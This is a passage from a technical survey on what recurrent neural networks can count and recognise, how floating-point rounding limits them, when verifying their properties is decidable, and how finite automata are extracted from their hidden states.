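No gate setting lets a GRU add a constant to its state, because the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate. A saturated update gate either keeps the old value or overwrites it with −1 or 1. Merrill proves that each unit of a saturated GRU can only take the values −1, 1 and the starting value 0. A saturated GRU with n units therefore has at most 3ⁿ states and is equivalent to a finite automaton. Saturated simple recurrent networks with tanh are also equivalent to finite automata, for the same reason that their units take finitely many values.

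Weiss and colleagues assume that numbers have finite precision and that the network takes one step per symbol, but they do not assume saturation. They argue that a GRU unit cannot count without limit because its state stays between −1 and 1. Even counting within a limited range requires the gates to hold precise values between 0 and 1, which are hard to find and maintain through training.

If a GRU's update gate z is slightly below 1 and its candidate is 1 for each a and −1 for each b, each symbol moves the state by about 1 − z near zero. After aⁿbⁿ the state is −(1 − zⁿ)² instead of 0. Measured in steps of size 1 − z, this is the same error as in the leaky LSTM. The LSTM can remove the error by setting its forget gate to 1, but a GRU with its update gate at 1 stops taking in new symbols.

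Some LSTM variants use fewer weights by tying the input gate to the forget gate, with i = 1 − f. Weiss and colleagues remark that such a cell cannot count without limit, for the same reason that a GRU cannot. Anyone analysing an LSTM therefore needs to know which variant the software implements.

A network could still spread a count over several units, for instance as the digits of a binary number. Weiss and colleagues rule this out for simple tanh networks if the counter has at least three digits and must go up on one symbol and down on another. Their argument uses the unit for the middle digit. From 1 (001), going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must give that unit a higher value than the "down" symbol does. From 3 (011), going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so "up" must give it a lower value. These requirements conflict because in a simple network each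 symbol adds the same amount to the unit's pre-activation in every state. The argument does not apply to the GRU, where the gates let a symbol's effect depend on the state.

### What trained networks learn to count

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject strings, and then tried longer ones:

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
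| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | correct up to about n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | correct up to about n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |

On strings whose letter counts differed by only a few, the LSTM scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, while the GRU scored about 87% on both. Plots showed some of the LSTM's units clearly rising and falling with the count, but no such pattern in the GRU's units.

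The LSTM's gates were not fully saturated, so its count drifted. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, which leaves a surplus of 1 after 100 pairs. Past n = 256, their network rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b. Other LSTMs have reached higher values of n. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) lists one from 2001 that was trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 30 and tested up to n = 1,000.

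Merrill's own 2019 experiments are the best evidence against a sharp division. He trained two-unit networks to predict the next symbol of aⁿbⁿc with n up to 1,000, then tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. The LSTM, the GRU and even the simple network predicted at least 99.9% of symbols correctly. GRUs can therefore count over a long range, though not by saturating their gates.

When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step, the LSTM's accuracy stayed at 99.9%, while the GRU's fell to 54% and the simple network's to 50%. A GRU has to fit thousands of counts between −1 and 1, so noise of this size wipes out the differences between them. In an LSTM, the gap between neighbouring counts can be ten times as large as the noise. But the test strings had more than 4,000 symbols, so 99.9% accuracy still allows about four wrong predictions per string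 and does not show that the LSTM counts exactly.

### What counting is enough for

A saturated LSTM compares weighted sums with a threshold, so it can test whether a counter is, for example, at most 5, as well as whether it is zero. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) defines a threshold counter machine that makes such tests, and proves that this machine recognises exactly the same languages as the general counter machine. The general machine tests only for zero, but it can add any whole number to a counter, and its updates can depend on the state as well as the symbol.

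A machine that tests whether a counter is zero and one that tests whether a counter is at most some constant can imitate each other's tests. A counter is 0 if it is at most 0 but not at most −1. To test whether a count is at most 5 using only zero tests, a machine can count in sixes and keep the remainder and the sign in its finite state. A non-negative count is at most 5 exactly when the number of sixes is zero.

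The simplified machine is weaker than both. It cannot recognise m a's followed by 2m b's, because it cannot add 2 for each a or change how it counts partway through the input. Merrill's result also does not prove that counter machines can imitate every saturated LSTM, which can apply a threshold to a weighted sum of several counters. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, rank more architectures in this way, but again only when saturated. They conjecture that a similar ranking holds for what unsaturated networks can learn in practice.

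Counters cannot store the order of what they have counted. To recognise a string followed by a marker and then the same string reversed, a machine must end up in a different configuration for each possible first half. With 20 letters, each a or b, there are 1,048,576 first halves. A machine with ten states and three counters that move by at most 1 per step can reach at most 10 × 41³ = 689,210 configurations, so some first halves must share a configuration. Adding counters only increases the string length at which this happens.

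Bracket languages illustrate the difference between counting and using a stack. Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings with one kind of bracket, and a single counter for the current depth can recognise it. Shuffle-2 has two kinds of bracket that must each balance but may cross, as in ([)], so two counters suffice. Dyck-2 also has two kinds but forbids crossing, so a machine must remember the order of all open brackets, which requires a stack.

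Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained networks with three to eight units to predict which brackets could come next. The training strings had up to 50 symbols. A test string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on strings of 52 to 100 symbols:

| Language | LSTM | GRU | Simple network |
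|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100% | 84.4% | 7.2% |
| Shuffle-2 | 99.4% | 93.1% | 2.8% |
| Shuffle-6 (six kinds) | 98.1% | 85.1% | 0.2% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

In one LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight cells each followed the depth of one kind of bracket. A separate LSTM with a single unit learned Dyck-1. On Dyck-2, the best LSTM reached only 48% even on strings as short as those in training.

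The Dyck-2 failure concerns nesting of unlimited depth. If the depth cannot exceed m, there are only 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 possible sequences of unclosed brackets, so a finite automaton can recognise the language. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies recurrent networks, including LSTMs, in this bounded setting.

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can count without limit, but strings of 100 symbols are too short to show it. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) repeated the Dyck-1 training with ten one-unit LSTMs and ten one-unit GRUs. The LSTMs again scored about 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols. On strings of 1,000 symbols, no network got any string entirely right. The first mistake came at position 917 on average for the LSTMs and 472 for the GRUs. A quick inspection found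 saturation in only a few networks.

Easy test strings can also make a network look as if it counts. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Mean accuracy was 99.3% when the negative examples were random strings, but 74.4% when they were near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. LSTMs with a trained final layer but recurrent weights left random did just as well on the near misses, at 74.5%.

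### What rounding does to a counter

A network on a real computer has only finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. Theorists avoid this limit by idealising the arithmetic. Merrill, for example, lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length, which is just enough to write down the count.

The limits of computer arithmetic come from rounding. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) explain in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that a floating-point number stores a fixed number p of significant binary digits. In the standard 32-bit format p is 24, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. A result above 1 but no more than halfway to that number rounds down to 1.

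A computer evaluates the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The result rounds to exactly 1 once the pre-activation a reaches 24 × ln 2 ≈ 16.6, where e⁻ᵃ falls to 2⁻²⁴. Software that calculates the sigmoid differently may need a pre-activation of up to about 17.3. A forget gate above this threshold does not leak, so the counting unit with pre-activations of 20 is exact at first.

At the other end of the range, rounding stops the counter from increasing. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, and 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The counter can still decrease, so after 16,777,221 a's and 16,777,216 b's it is at 0, and the network wrongly accepts the string.

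The same reasoning gives the limits for other formats, if the network does all its arithmetic in that format:

| Format | Significant digits p | Sigmoid becomes exactly 1 at about | Adding 1 has no effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 256 |
| 16-bit float | 11 | 7.6 | 2,048 |
| 32-bit float | 24 | 16.6 | 16,777,216 |
| 64-bit float | 53 | 36.7 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |

Lower precision makes exact saturation easier to reach but reduces the largest count a network can hold. Converting a network to another number format can change which strings it accepts, so a claim about its language should name the format. For example, Nowak and colleagues report that one type of state-space model with non-negative decay factors cannot tell odd counts from even ones in floating-point arithmetic, but can with unsigned integers that wrap around to 0 when they overflow.

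Rounding affects the hidden state h at much lower counts than it affects the cell c. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input reaches about 9, so the counting unit has the same hidden value at 10, 11 and 1,000. Dave and colleagues identify this as one reason classifiers fail on counting tasks, since the final layer receives only h. Someone who records h but not c could not use that unit to distinguish these counts.

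### Finding a counter in a trained network

A finite automaton for a network that counts is useful only up to a stated length. The smallest automaton that recognises aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to N has 2N + 2 states, or 202 for N = 100. A faithful automaton for the 32-bit counter would need tens of millions of states. The cell values are therefore worth checking for counters before using any extraction method.

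The simplest test is to repeat one symbol or short pattern far beyond the length of the longest training sequence and plot each cell's value. A counter changes by the same amount with each repetition. In a leaky cell, the changes shrink until the value levels off. A unit that behaves like part of a finite automaton soon settles or repeats a cycle. The test should cover every symbol and common patterns, because a cell may count only in certain contexts.

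If a cell does count, the next step is to test how far. El-Naggar and colleagues used zigzag strings, with j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, for values of j from 10 to 1,000. The value left in the cell at the end of the first zigzag also helps to identify the fault. It grows in proportion to j if the up and down steps differ in size, and roughly with j² if the forget gate leaks and j is well below the memory time. In their test with j = 500, the LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the brackets balanced, as a leak would cause, while the GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

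The analyst can also check the forget gate's pre-activations. If they stay above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, the cell has no leak. If they are around 7, the count will drift within a few dozen steps. The analyst should then test the network on both aⁿbⁿ and near misses such as aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, increasing n and noting the first wrong answer. At that point, an automaton that counts perfectly stops matching the network, even if it describes the intended language correctly.

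A finite automaton can sometimes describe a network that has a counting cell. Suzgun and colleagues found units that only counted the length of the input, and this count may not affect the output. To check, one can set the cell to its value from a much longer string, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and continue with various inputs. If the outputs never change, an automaton can probably ignore that cell. Otherwise, any description of the network as an automaton should state the largest count for which it has been checked.

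## Stating the property and knowing what can be decided

If a network counts correctly up to n = 100, the claim that it accepts aⁿbⁿ is true for strings of up to 200 symbols but may be false for longer ones. A claim that a verifier can check therefore needs three parts: a set of inputs, a horizon and a condition on the output. These parts and the type of network determine whether any algorithm can decide the claim.

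### The set of inputs

For audio, images and sensor readings, the usual set is a box, which contains every sequence whose numbers each differ from the recorded ones by at most ε. A ball limits the total change instead, which Bollig measures by adding up the absolute changes. The same ε can therefore allow very different amounts of total change. In a recording of 100 frames with 40 numbers each, a box with ε = 0.01 allows a total change of up to 40. A ball of the same size around each frame allows up to 1, and a ball around the whole recording allows only 0.01.

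Text comes from a finite alphabet of symbols or words, so the set of inputs of a given length is finite, but it can still be too large to list. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A box around the vectors that represent the words is easier to handle, but most points in it correspond to no word, so a violation found there may not matter.

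A controller works in a closed loop, so the claim also needs a model of the environment. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a model that amounts to the following loop:

- xₜ = O(eₜ), what the network observes of the environment's state eₜ
- sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), the network's full state
- aₜ = A(sₜ), the action
- eₜ₊₁ ∈ E(eₜ, aₜ), the environment's next state

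E returns a set of possible next states, such as all the positions to which wind might push a landing spacecraft. A proof covers every choice from these sets, but its value depends on how accurate the model is. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their environments with piecewise-linear approximations, which are made of straight pieces. A proof about such a model covers the original equations only if the sets also allow for the approximation error.

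### Three claims as formulas

The robustness claim for a recorded sequence x̄₁, …, x̄ₖ that the network assigns to class A reads:

for all x₁, …, xₖ: if every coordinate of every xₜ is within ε of x̄ₜ, then score(A) − score(B) ≥ 0 for every other class B

The horizon is k, and the scores come from the state after step k. With "≥", a tie between A and another class counts as robust. Bollig's version requires the set of top-scoring classes to stay the same, so a new tie violates it.

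Claims about controllers usually concern a whole run, meaning the sequence of states that the loop passes through. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- ○φ: φ holds at the next step
- □φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always")
- ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually")
- ψ U φ: φ holds now or later, and ψ holds at every step until then

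Hosseini and colleagues use a version whose basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment's state. A system satisfies a formula if every run from every allowed starting state satisfies it.

One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart. With θ for the pole's angle from the vertical and p for the cart's position, an "always" claim is

□(|θ| ≤ π/20 and |p| ≤ 1)

Their paper gives this condition with θ instead of |θ|, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. A verifier can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks only the formula it is given.

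In another task, the network has to swing a pendulum upright. If y is the height of the free end and 1 is the highest point, an "eventually" claim is

◇(y ≥ 0.95)

The operators also combine. ◇□φ means that the system reaches φ and stays there, while □◇φ means only that it keeps returning.

With a horizon of k steps, "always" becomes a list of conditions, one for each step, joined by "and", and "eventually" becomes the same list joined by "or". The "or" has to be evaluated for each run, because different runs may bring the pendulum upright at different steps. Checking each step separately across all runs could fail even though every run succeeds.

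One finite run is enough to refute an "always" claim. Refuting an "eventually" claim without a horizon takes a run that never reaches the goal, usually shown by finding a loop. For example, if the environment and the network are in exactly the same state at steps 12 and 30, and the goal has not occurred by step 30, the steps between them can repeat forever. For an LSTM, both h and c must match. The counting unit in the previous section has the same rounded h at 10 and at 1,000, so a repeated h alone would suggest a loop that does not exist.

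### A fixed horizon: decidable but hard

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Such an algorithm exists for a simple network with ReLU activations and a fixed horizon. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we choose one of these for every unit at every step, the computation is linear, and linear programming can determine whether that case contains a violation. There are finitely many cases, so the algorithm can check them all. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this works for every temporal formula with a fixed horizon, provided the environment is also piecewise linear.

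The number of cases is the difficulty. Two layers of 32 units over ten steps contain 640 ReLUs, which gives up to 2⁶⁴⁰ cases. Bollig's notes include a proof that finding a violation is NP-hard even in a feed-forward network, by showing that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem, 3SAT. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

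1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network can add up such expressions to count the satisfied conditions. It can also check that each input r is really 0 or 1, because ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only at those two values. Asking whether the count can reach the full number of conditions while every check stays at zero is then the same as solving 3SAT. A recurrent network can compute one layer of this network per step, so its fixed-horizon checks are just as hard.

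All known algorithms for NP-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case, but a particular check may be much easier. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a simulated lunar lander's tilt stays below π/30 at a given step. Their method took 0.2 seconds for step 3, 33 seconds for step 4 and 396 seconds for step 10.

### What sigmoid and tanh add

Multiplying varying quantities, as LSTMs and GRUs do, does not by itself make exact checks undecidable. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and Bollig cites a later result that doubly exponential time is enough. Exact checks on an LSTM with piecewise-linear substitutes for sigmoid and tanh would therefore be decidable over any fixed number of time steps.

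The real sigmoid brings in the exponential function, since y = σ(z) is true exactly when

y · (1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ

tanh has a similar equation. An exact claim about an LSTM over a fixed number of steps thus becomes a statement about addition, multiplication and exponentials. Whether an algorithm can decide all such statements is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, and Bollig's notes of April 2026 give the answer as unknown.

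A solution to Tarski's problem would settle these claims about LSTMs, but the claims might be decidable even if the general problem is not. Bollig's proof translates every statement with exponentials back into one about neural networks, but the translation uses a logarithmic version of ReLU, which LSTMs do not contain. It also allows arbitrary mixtures of "for all" and "there exists", while a robustness claim needs only "for all".

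In practice, the gap for robustness claims is narrow. A computer can bound eᶻ as tightly as necessary, and splitting the input box into smaller boxes tightens the bounds on the scores. Enough splitting proves the claim if the smallest difference between the scores is 0.01 and finds a violation if it is −0.01, though either may take exponentially many boxes. The procedure can run forever only when the smallest difference is exactly 0.

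### No horizon: undecidable in general

Without a horizon, no general algorithm can verify even simple ReLU networks. The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with an unlimited memory tape. No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine ever stops.

Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a simple recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the construction. It replaces the tape with two stacks of 0s and 1s and stores each stack as the base-4 digits of one number. The stack 1011, read from the top, becomes

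1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 ≈ 0.270

Multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting the top symbol removes that symbol. Dividing the number by 4 and adding a quarter of a new symbol puts the new one on top. The network can read the top symbol because the number is at least 0.25 if that symbol is 1 and below 0.084 if it is 0. Another unit stays at 0 until the machine stops, then becomes 1.

Hosseini and colleagues place such a network in an environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some c between 0 and 1, the claim "eventually the action exceeds c" is then true exactly when the Turing machine stops. An algorithm that decided every "eventually" claim would also decide whether any given Turing machine stops, which is impossible.

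The result rules out a single algorithm that decides every claim about every network, but it doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases. For example, a short calculation proves that the one-unit LSTM in the first section stays below 9 at every horizon. Still, every sound method for unlimited horizons must leave some questions unanswered.

The same limit applies to claims about formal languages. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide whether a simple ReLU network with a sigmoid output accepts at least one string. His proof uses an automaton that moves between states at random, and the network's hidden state stores the probability of being in each state. No algorithm can decide whether some string gives such an automaton a high enough probability of accepting. A network accepts no strings exactly when it agrees with the finite automaton that rejects every string, so no algorithm can decide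 in general whether a simple ReLU network agrees with a given finite automaton.

### Comparing probabilities with an automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera compare language models, which assign a probability to each string, with automata that do the same. They call a model consistent if its probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1 over all strings.

| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
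| simple, ReLU | same probabilities as the automaton on all strings? | undecidable |
| simple, ReLU | how large is the distance, by any measure? | not computable |
| simple, ReLU | same probabilities on strings of up to m symbols? | decidable, but EXP-hard |
| simple, consistent, any computable activation | does the difference exceed c on some string? | decidable |
| the same, and by extension LSTM and GRU | does it exceed c on some string of up to m symbols? | NP-hard |

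The proof for the first row uses an automaton with one state and one symbol, which continues or stops with probability ½ each time. The network simulates a Turing machine and gives the same two probabilities while the machine runs. If the machine halts, the network's probability of continuing changes to ⅔. The automaton and the network therefore agree on all strings exactly when the machine never halts. Any distance between them is zero only if they agree, so computing it would also decide whether the machine halts, which is undecidable.

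EXP-hard means that no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the length of its input. The input includes the limit m, written in binary, so a limit of about a million takes only 20 digits.

The decidable case has a short proof. Let c be 0.01, and list strings until both models have assigned at least 99% of their total probability. Every other string has a probability of at most 0.01 in either model, so its two probabilities differ by at most 0.01, and only the listed strings need to be compared.

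This result has limited practical use. There are more than a million strings of 20 letters over the alphabet {a, b}, so their average probability is below one in a million. Two models can therefore disagree completely about most long strings without their probabilities for any of them differing by as much as 0.01. The user must also know that the network is consistent, and Chen and colleagues proved that consistency is undecidable for simple ReLU networks. The definition also requires an activation function that maps rational numbers to rational numbers. The exact sigmoid and tanh do not, but their rounded versions on a computer do.

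The NP-hardness in the last row comes from the automaton's random branching. The network in the proof has no memory, so Marzouk and de la Higuera can extend the result to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. The proof does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether exact equivalence is undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

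### What limited precision changes

The best evidence on networks with gates comes from state-space models. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study layers of the form

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

Unlike an LSTM's gates, this gate does not depend on the previous hidden state. The question is whether the model accepts any input at all. Many safety claims reduce to this question. For example, the claim that a model rejects every text containing a forbidden symbol is false exactly when the model accepts some text with that symbol.

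With unlimited precision, it is undecidable whether the model accepts any string. The proof uses Minsky machines, which have two counters and can simulate any Turing machine. The input string lists the steps of a supposed run, the state tracks both counters, and further layers check that every step was allowed. The model accepts some string exactly when the machine has a run that reaches its final state. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

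This argument needs only two exact counters and a simple check at each step. An idealised LSTM with saturated gates can provide both, as the previous section showed, so the question is undecidable for it too. The question is decidable for a saturated GRU because it has finitely many states.

Alsmann and Lange then consider two practical limits. If the input may have at most N symbols, and problem size is measured by N itself rather than its number of digits, the question is NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard, but a solution can be checked quickly once found. If the number of bits is fixed at six or more, the question is decidable for inputs of any length. For models whose gates depend on the input, it is then PSPACE-complete, which means that a modest amount of memory is enough to solve it, but known algorithms may need exponential time.

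A model with fixed precision has finitely many states. If it accepts a string longer than the number of states, some state must occur twice, and deleting the symbols between the two occurrences leaves a shorter string that the model still accepts. A search for an accepted string can therefore stop after checking every string no longer than the number of states.

The same reasoning applies to an LSTM on a real computer. With 20 units and 32-bit numbers, h and c take up 1,280 bits, so the shortest accepted string has fewer than 2¹²⁸⁰ symbols, or about 10³⁸⁵. The unlimited question becomes a fixed-horizon one, but the horizon is far too long to check step by step. In a closed loop, the argument holds only if the environment also has finitely many states.

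### Choosing a method

The size of a network doesn't reliably predict how long it will take to verify. Hosseini and colleagues tried to prove that two pole-balancing networks, each with 32 recurrent units, keep the pole within four angle limits. For the network with two layers of 16 units, every check finished within 12 seconds. For the network with one layer of 32, two of the four checks were still running at the time limit of 10,000 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try a method that needs little compute first.

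The answers in the table apply only when the method suits the type of network. For example, exact solving gives exact answers for piecewise-linear networks. An LSTM first needs approximations of its sigmoid, tanh and products, which can turn a definite answer into "unknown". "Probably true" means a search found no violation, with or without a statistical guarantee. Measuring exactly how many inputs violate a claim is at least as hard as finding out whether any do.

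| Question | Behaviour of the state | Method | Possible answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim hold for k steps? | any, but best if disturbances shrink | bound propagation | proved, unknown | low |
| The same, when the bounds are too loose | best if few gates or ReLUs can change their behaviour within the input set | splitting cases, exact solving | proved, refuted, unknown if time runs out | exponential in the worst case |
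| Does an "always" claim hold at every horizon? | settles, or stays within a limited region | invariant | proved, unknown | one-step checks, plus the search for a suitable set |
| Does an "eventually" claim fail? | settles or cycles away from the goal | search for a repeated state | refuted, unknown | exponential in the worst case |
| Does the network agree with a formal language? | holds or switches; if it counts, only up to a stated length | automaton extraction | refuted if the network confirms the counterexample, otherwise probably true | many runs, and more for larger automata |
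| How often does the claim fail? | any, including drifting and counting | sampling | refuted, probably true | many runs if failures are rare |

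## Extracting an automaton by grouping hidden states

A researcher can compare a network with a formal language by sorting the network's continuous hidden states into a few groups and treating each group as one state of an automaton. The resulting surrogate automaton is small enough to draw and check exhaustively. Grouping requires access to the network's hidden states, whereas the query methods in the next section mainly use its outputs on chosen strings.

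### The procedure

1. Run the trained network on many sequences.
2. Record the full state after every prefix, including the empty one, together with the network's output there.
3. Divide the recorded states into groups.
4. For each group and each symbol, look up which group the network moves to next. Give each group the output of its members, and make the group that contains the starting state the start of the automaton.
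5. Merge groups that no continuation can tell apart.

The last step is minimisation. Hopcroft's algorithm of 1971 starts with two blocks, the accepting states and the rejecting states, and splits a block whenever one symbol takes its members to different blocks. When no block needs splitting, the blocks are the states of the smallest equivalent automaton. Minimisation doesn't change which strings the automaton accepts, so any error in the automaton must come from an earlier step.

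The choice of sequences matters because an automaton has no transition for a state and symbol that never occurred together. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extracted automata that output a string instead of a yes or no, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They added artificial words to the training words before recording states. Without the artificial words, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation data they tested.

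### Parity by hand

Suppose a GRU with one unit reads 0s and 1s and has to report whether the number of 1s is odd. Its final layer answers "odd" if h is above 0.5. These are invented states for nine prefixes:

| Prefix | none | 0 | 1 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Output | even | even | odd | odd | odd | even | odd | even | even |

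Splitting the hidden states at 0.5 gives a low group and a high group. Every recorded 0 keeps the state in its group and every recorded 1 moves it to the other group, so the extracted automaton is the two-state parity automaton from the first section.

If the boundary is at 0.75 instead, 0.65 and 0.70 fall into the low group. On the symbol 1, the network moves from 0.10 to 0.85 and from 0.15 to 0.80, both in the high group, but from 0.70 to 0.30, in the low group. The transition is now nondeterministic because the same group and symbol lead to two different groups.

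One remedy is to keep only the most common transition for each group and input symbol. The low group then moves to the high group on a 1, as it does in two of three cases, and every other transition leads to the low group. The resulting automaton is deterministic, but it accepts the strings that end in an odd number of consecutive 1s. It is wrong on three of the nine prefixes, because it rejects 10 and 100 and accepts 101.

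The other remedy is to split the group that causes the conflict. A new boundary anywhere between 0.30 and 0.65 separates 0.65 and 0.70 from the low values and leaves three groups with no conflicts. The middle and high groups are both labelled "odd", and both move to the middle group on a 0 and to the low group on a 1. Minimisation therefore merges them and recovers the parity automaton. Ginn and colleagues combine the two remedies by training a small classifier to split a group when the conflicting transitions are frequent, and dropping those transitions when they are rare.

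Extracting the correct automaton can still leave a fault in the network undetected. After a 1, each 0 lowers h, from 0.85 to 0.70 and then 0.65. If h keeps falling by 0.05 per step, it reaches 0.45 after a 1 and six 0s, and the network outputs "even". The automaton outputs "odd" after a 1 and any number of 0s. The sample doesn't show this disagreement because its strings have at most three symbols.

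### Grids and clusters

The simplest way to group hidden states is to divide the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which splits the state space into a grid. Omlin and Giles (1996) took this approach in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, and their algorithm can extract several different automata from one network. The only parameter to choose is q, but the grid for n units has qⁿ cells. With q = 2, 8 units give 256 cells and 100 units give about 10³⁰.

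With so many cells, the main problem is that most sampled states have a cell to themselves, so the automaton only lists the sampled strings. Memory is less of a problem because the program has to store only the cells that the network visits. A coarse grid's boundaries don't depend on where the states lie, so they can cut through a dense group or put unlike states together, as the boundary at 0.75 did.

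Clustering places the boundaries according to the data. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns every state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The number of groups is k, regardless of how many units the network has. The user has to choose k. Because k-means ignores outputs and transitions, it can still group two states that need different continuations. Choosing a k that is somewhat too large does less harm than choosing one that is too small, since minimisation can merge the surplus groups.

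The extracted automaton can still have far more states than the minimum. Ginn and colleagues' automaton for inflecting Cebuano words had 280 states and an expert's had 30, although both were right on 86.5% of test words. Across all languages with inflection data, accuracy ranged from 38% to 99%.

A third option is to reduce the number of dimensions before laying a grid. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the recorded states vary most. Projecting a 128-unit state onto three of these directions and cutting each into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, compared with 10¹²⁸ without the projection. However, a direction with little variance may still carry a bit that decides the output. If the projection drops that direction, two states that differ only in that bit fall into the same cell, however finely the user cuts the directions that remain.

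### Merging prefixes by behaviour

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid choosing the number of groups in advance. They first build a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix in the sample and a transition for each added symbol. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but accepts nothing else. They then merge two states if

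- the network gives both the same output, and
- the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

Merging states creates loops, which let the automaton accept strings of any length. For example, if the states for the empty prefix and the prefix "0" merge, the transition between them becomes a loop on the symbol 0.

Saturation suggests a value for κ. In a fully saturated simple network with tanh, every coordinate is −1 or 1. Two different states of a 100-unit network then differ in at least one coordinate, so their cosine is at most 0.98, and any κ below 0.02 keeps them apart. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of this result for networks that are only nearly saturated, and use κ = 0.01.

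The rule compares only the outputs at the two prefixes. If both prefixes give "reject" but the same next symbol leads one to "accept" and the other to "reject", merging them produces a nondeterministic automaton that accepts both longer strings. The similarity condition makes this unlikely, since nearly identical states should respond almost the same way to later symbols, and in the experiments the merged automata still gave the right answers on the sample.

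Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the Tomita languages, the standard benchmark of seven small regular languages over two letters. They used simple tanh networks with 100 units, built each tree from 300 strings of ten symbols, and checked the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. For the first six languages, state merging and k-means with 20 clusters both found the correct automaton every time. On the seventh, whose strings have the form b…ba…ab…ba…a, state merging averaged 99.6% accuracy, compared with 57% for k-means, and recovered the exact automaton in three of five runs.

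The extracted automaton depends heavily on the tolerance κ. For the language of repeated ab, κ = 0.5 merged too many hidden states and gave an automaton that accepts only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. Setting κ too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, provided the sample is large enough to fill in the missing transitions.

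### Why an LSTM needs both vectors

Every method so far assumes that the recorded state and the next symbol determine the next state. For an LSTM, this is true only if the recorded state includes both h and c. The counting unit's h rounds to the same value after 10 a's and after 1,000, so any grouping of h alone puts these two states together, even though ten b's would take their cell values to 0 and 990 respectively.

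Ginn and colleagues chose simple networks partly because, they argue, the next hidden state of an LSTM or GRU does not depend on the current state alone. This is true of an LSTM's h taken without c, but not of its full state, h and c together, or of a GRU's hidden state. They also cite a 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which found that automata are harder to extract from gated networks.

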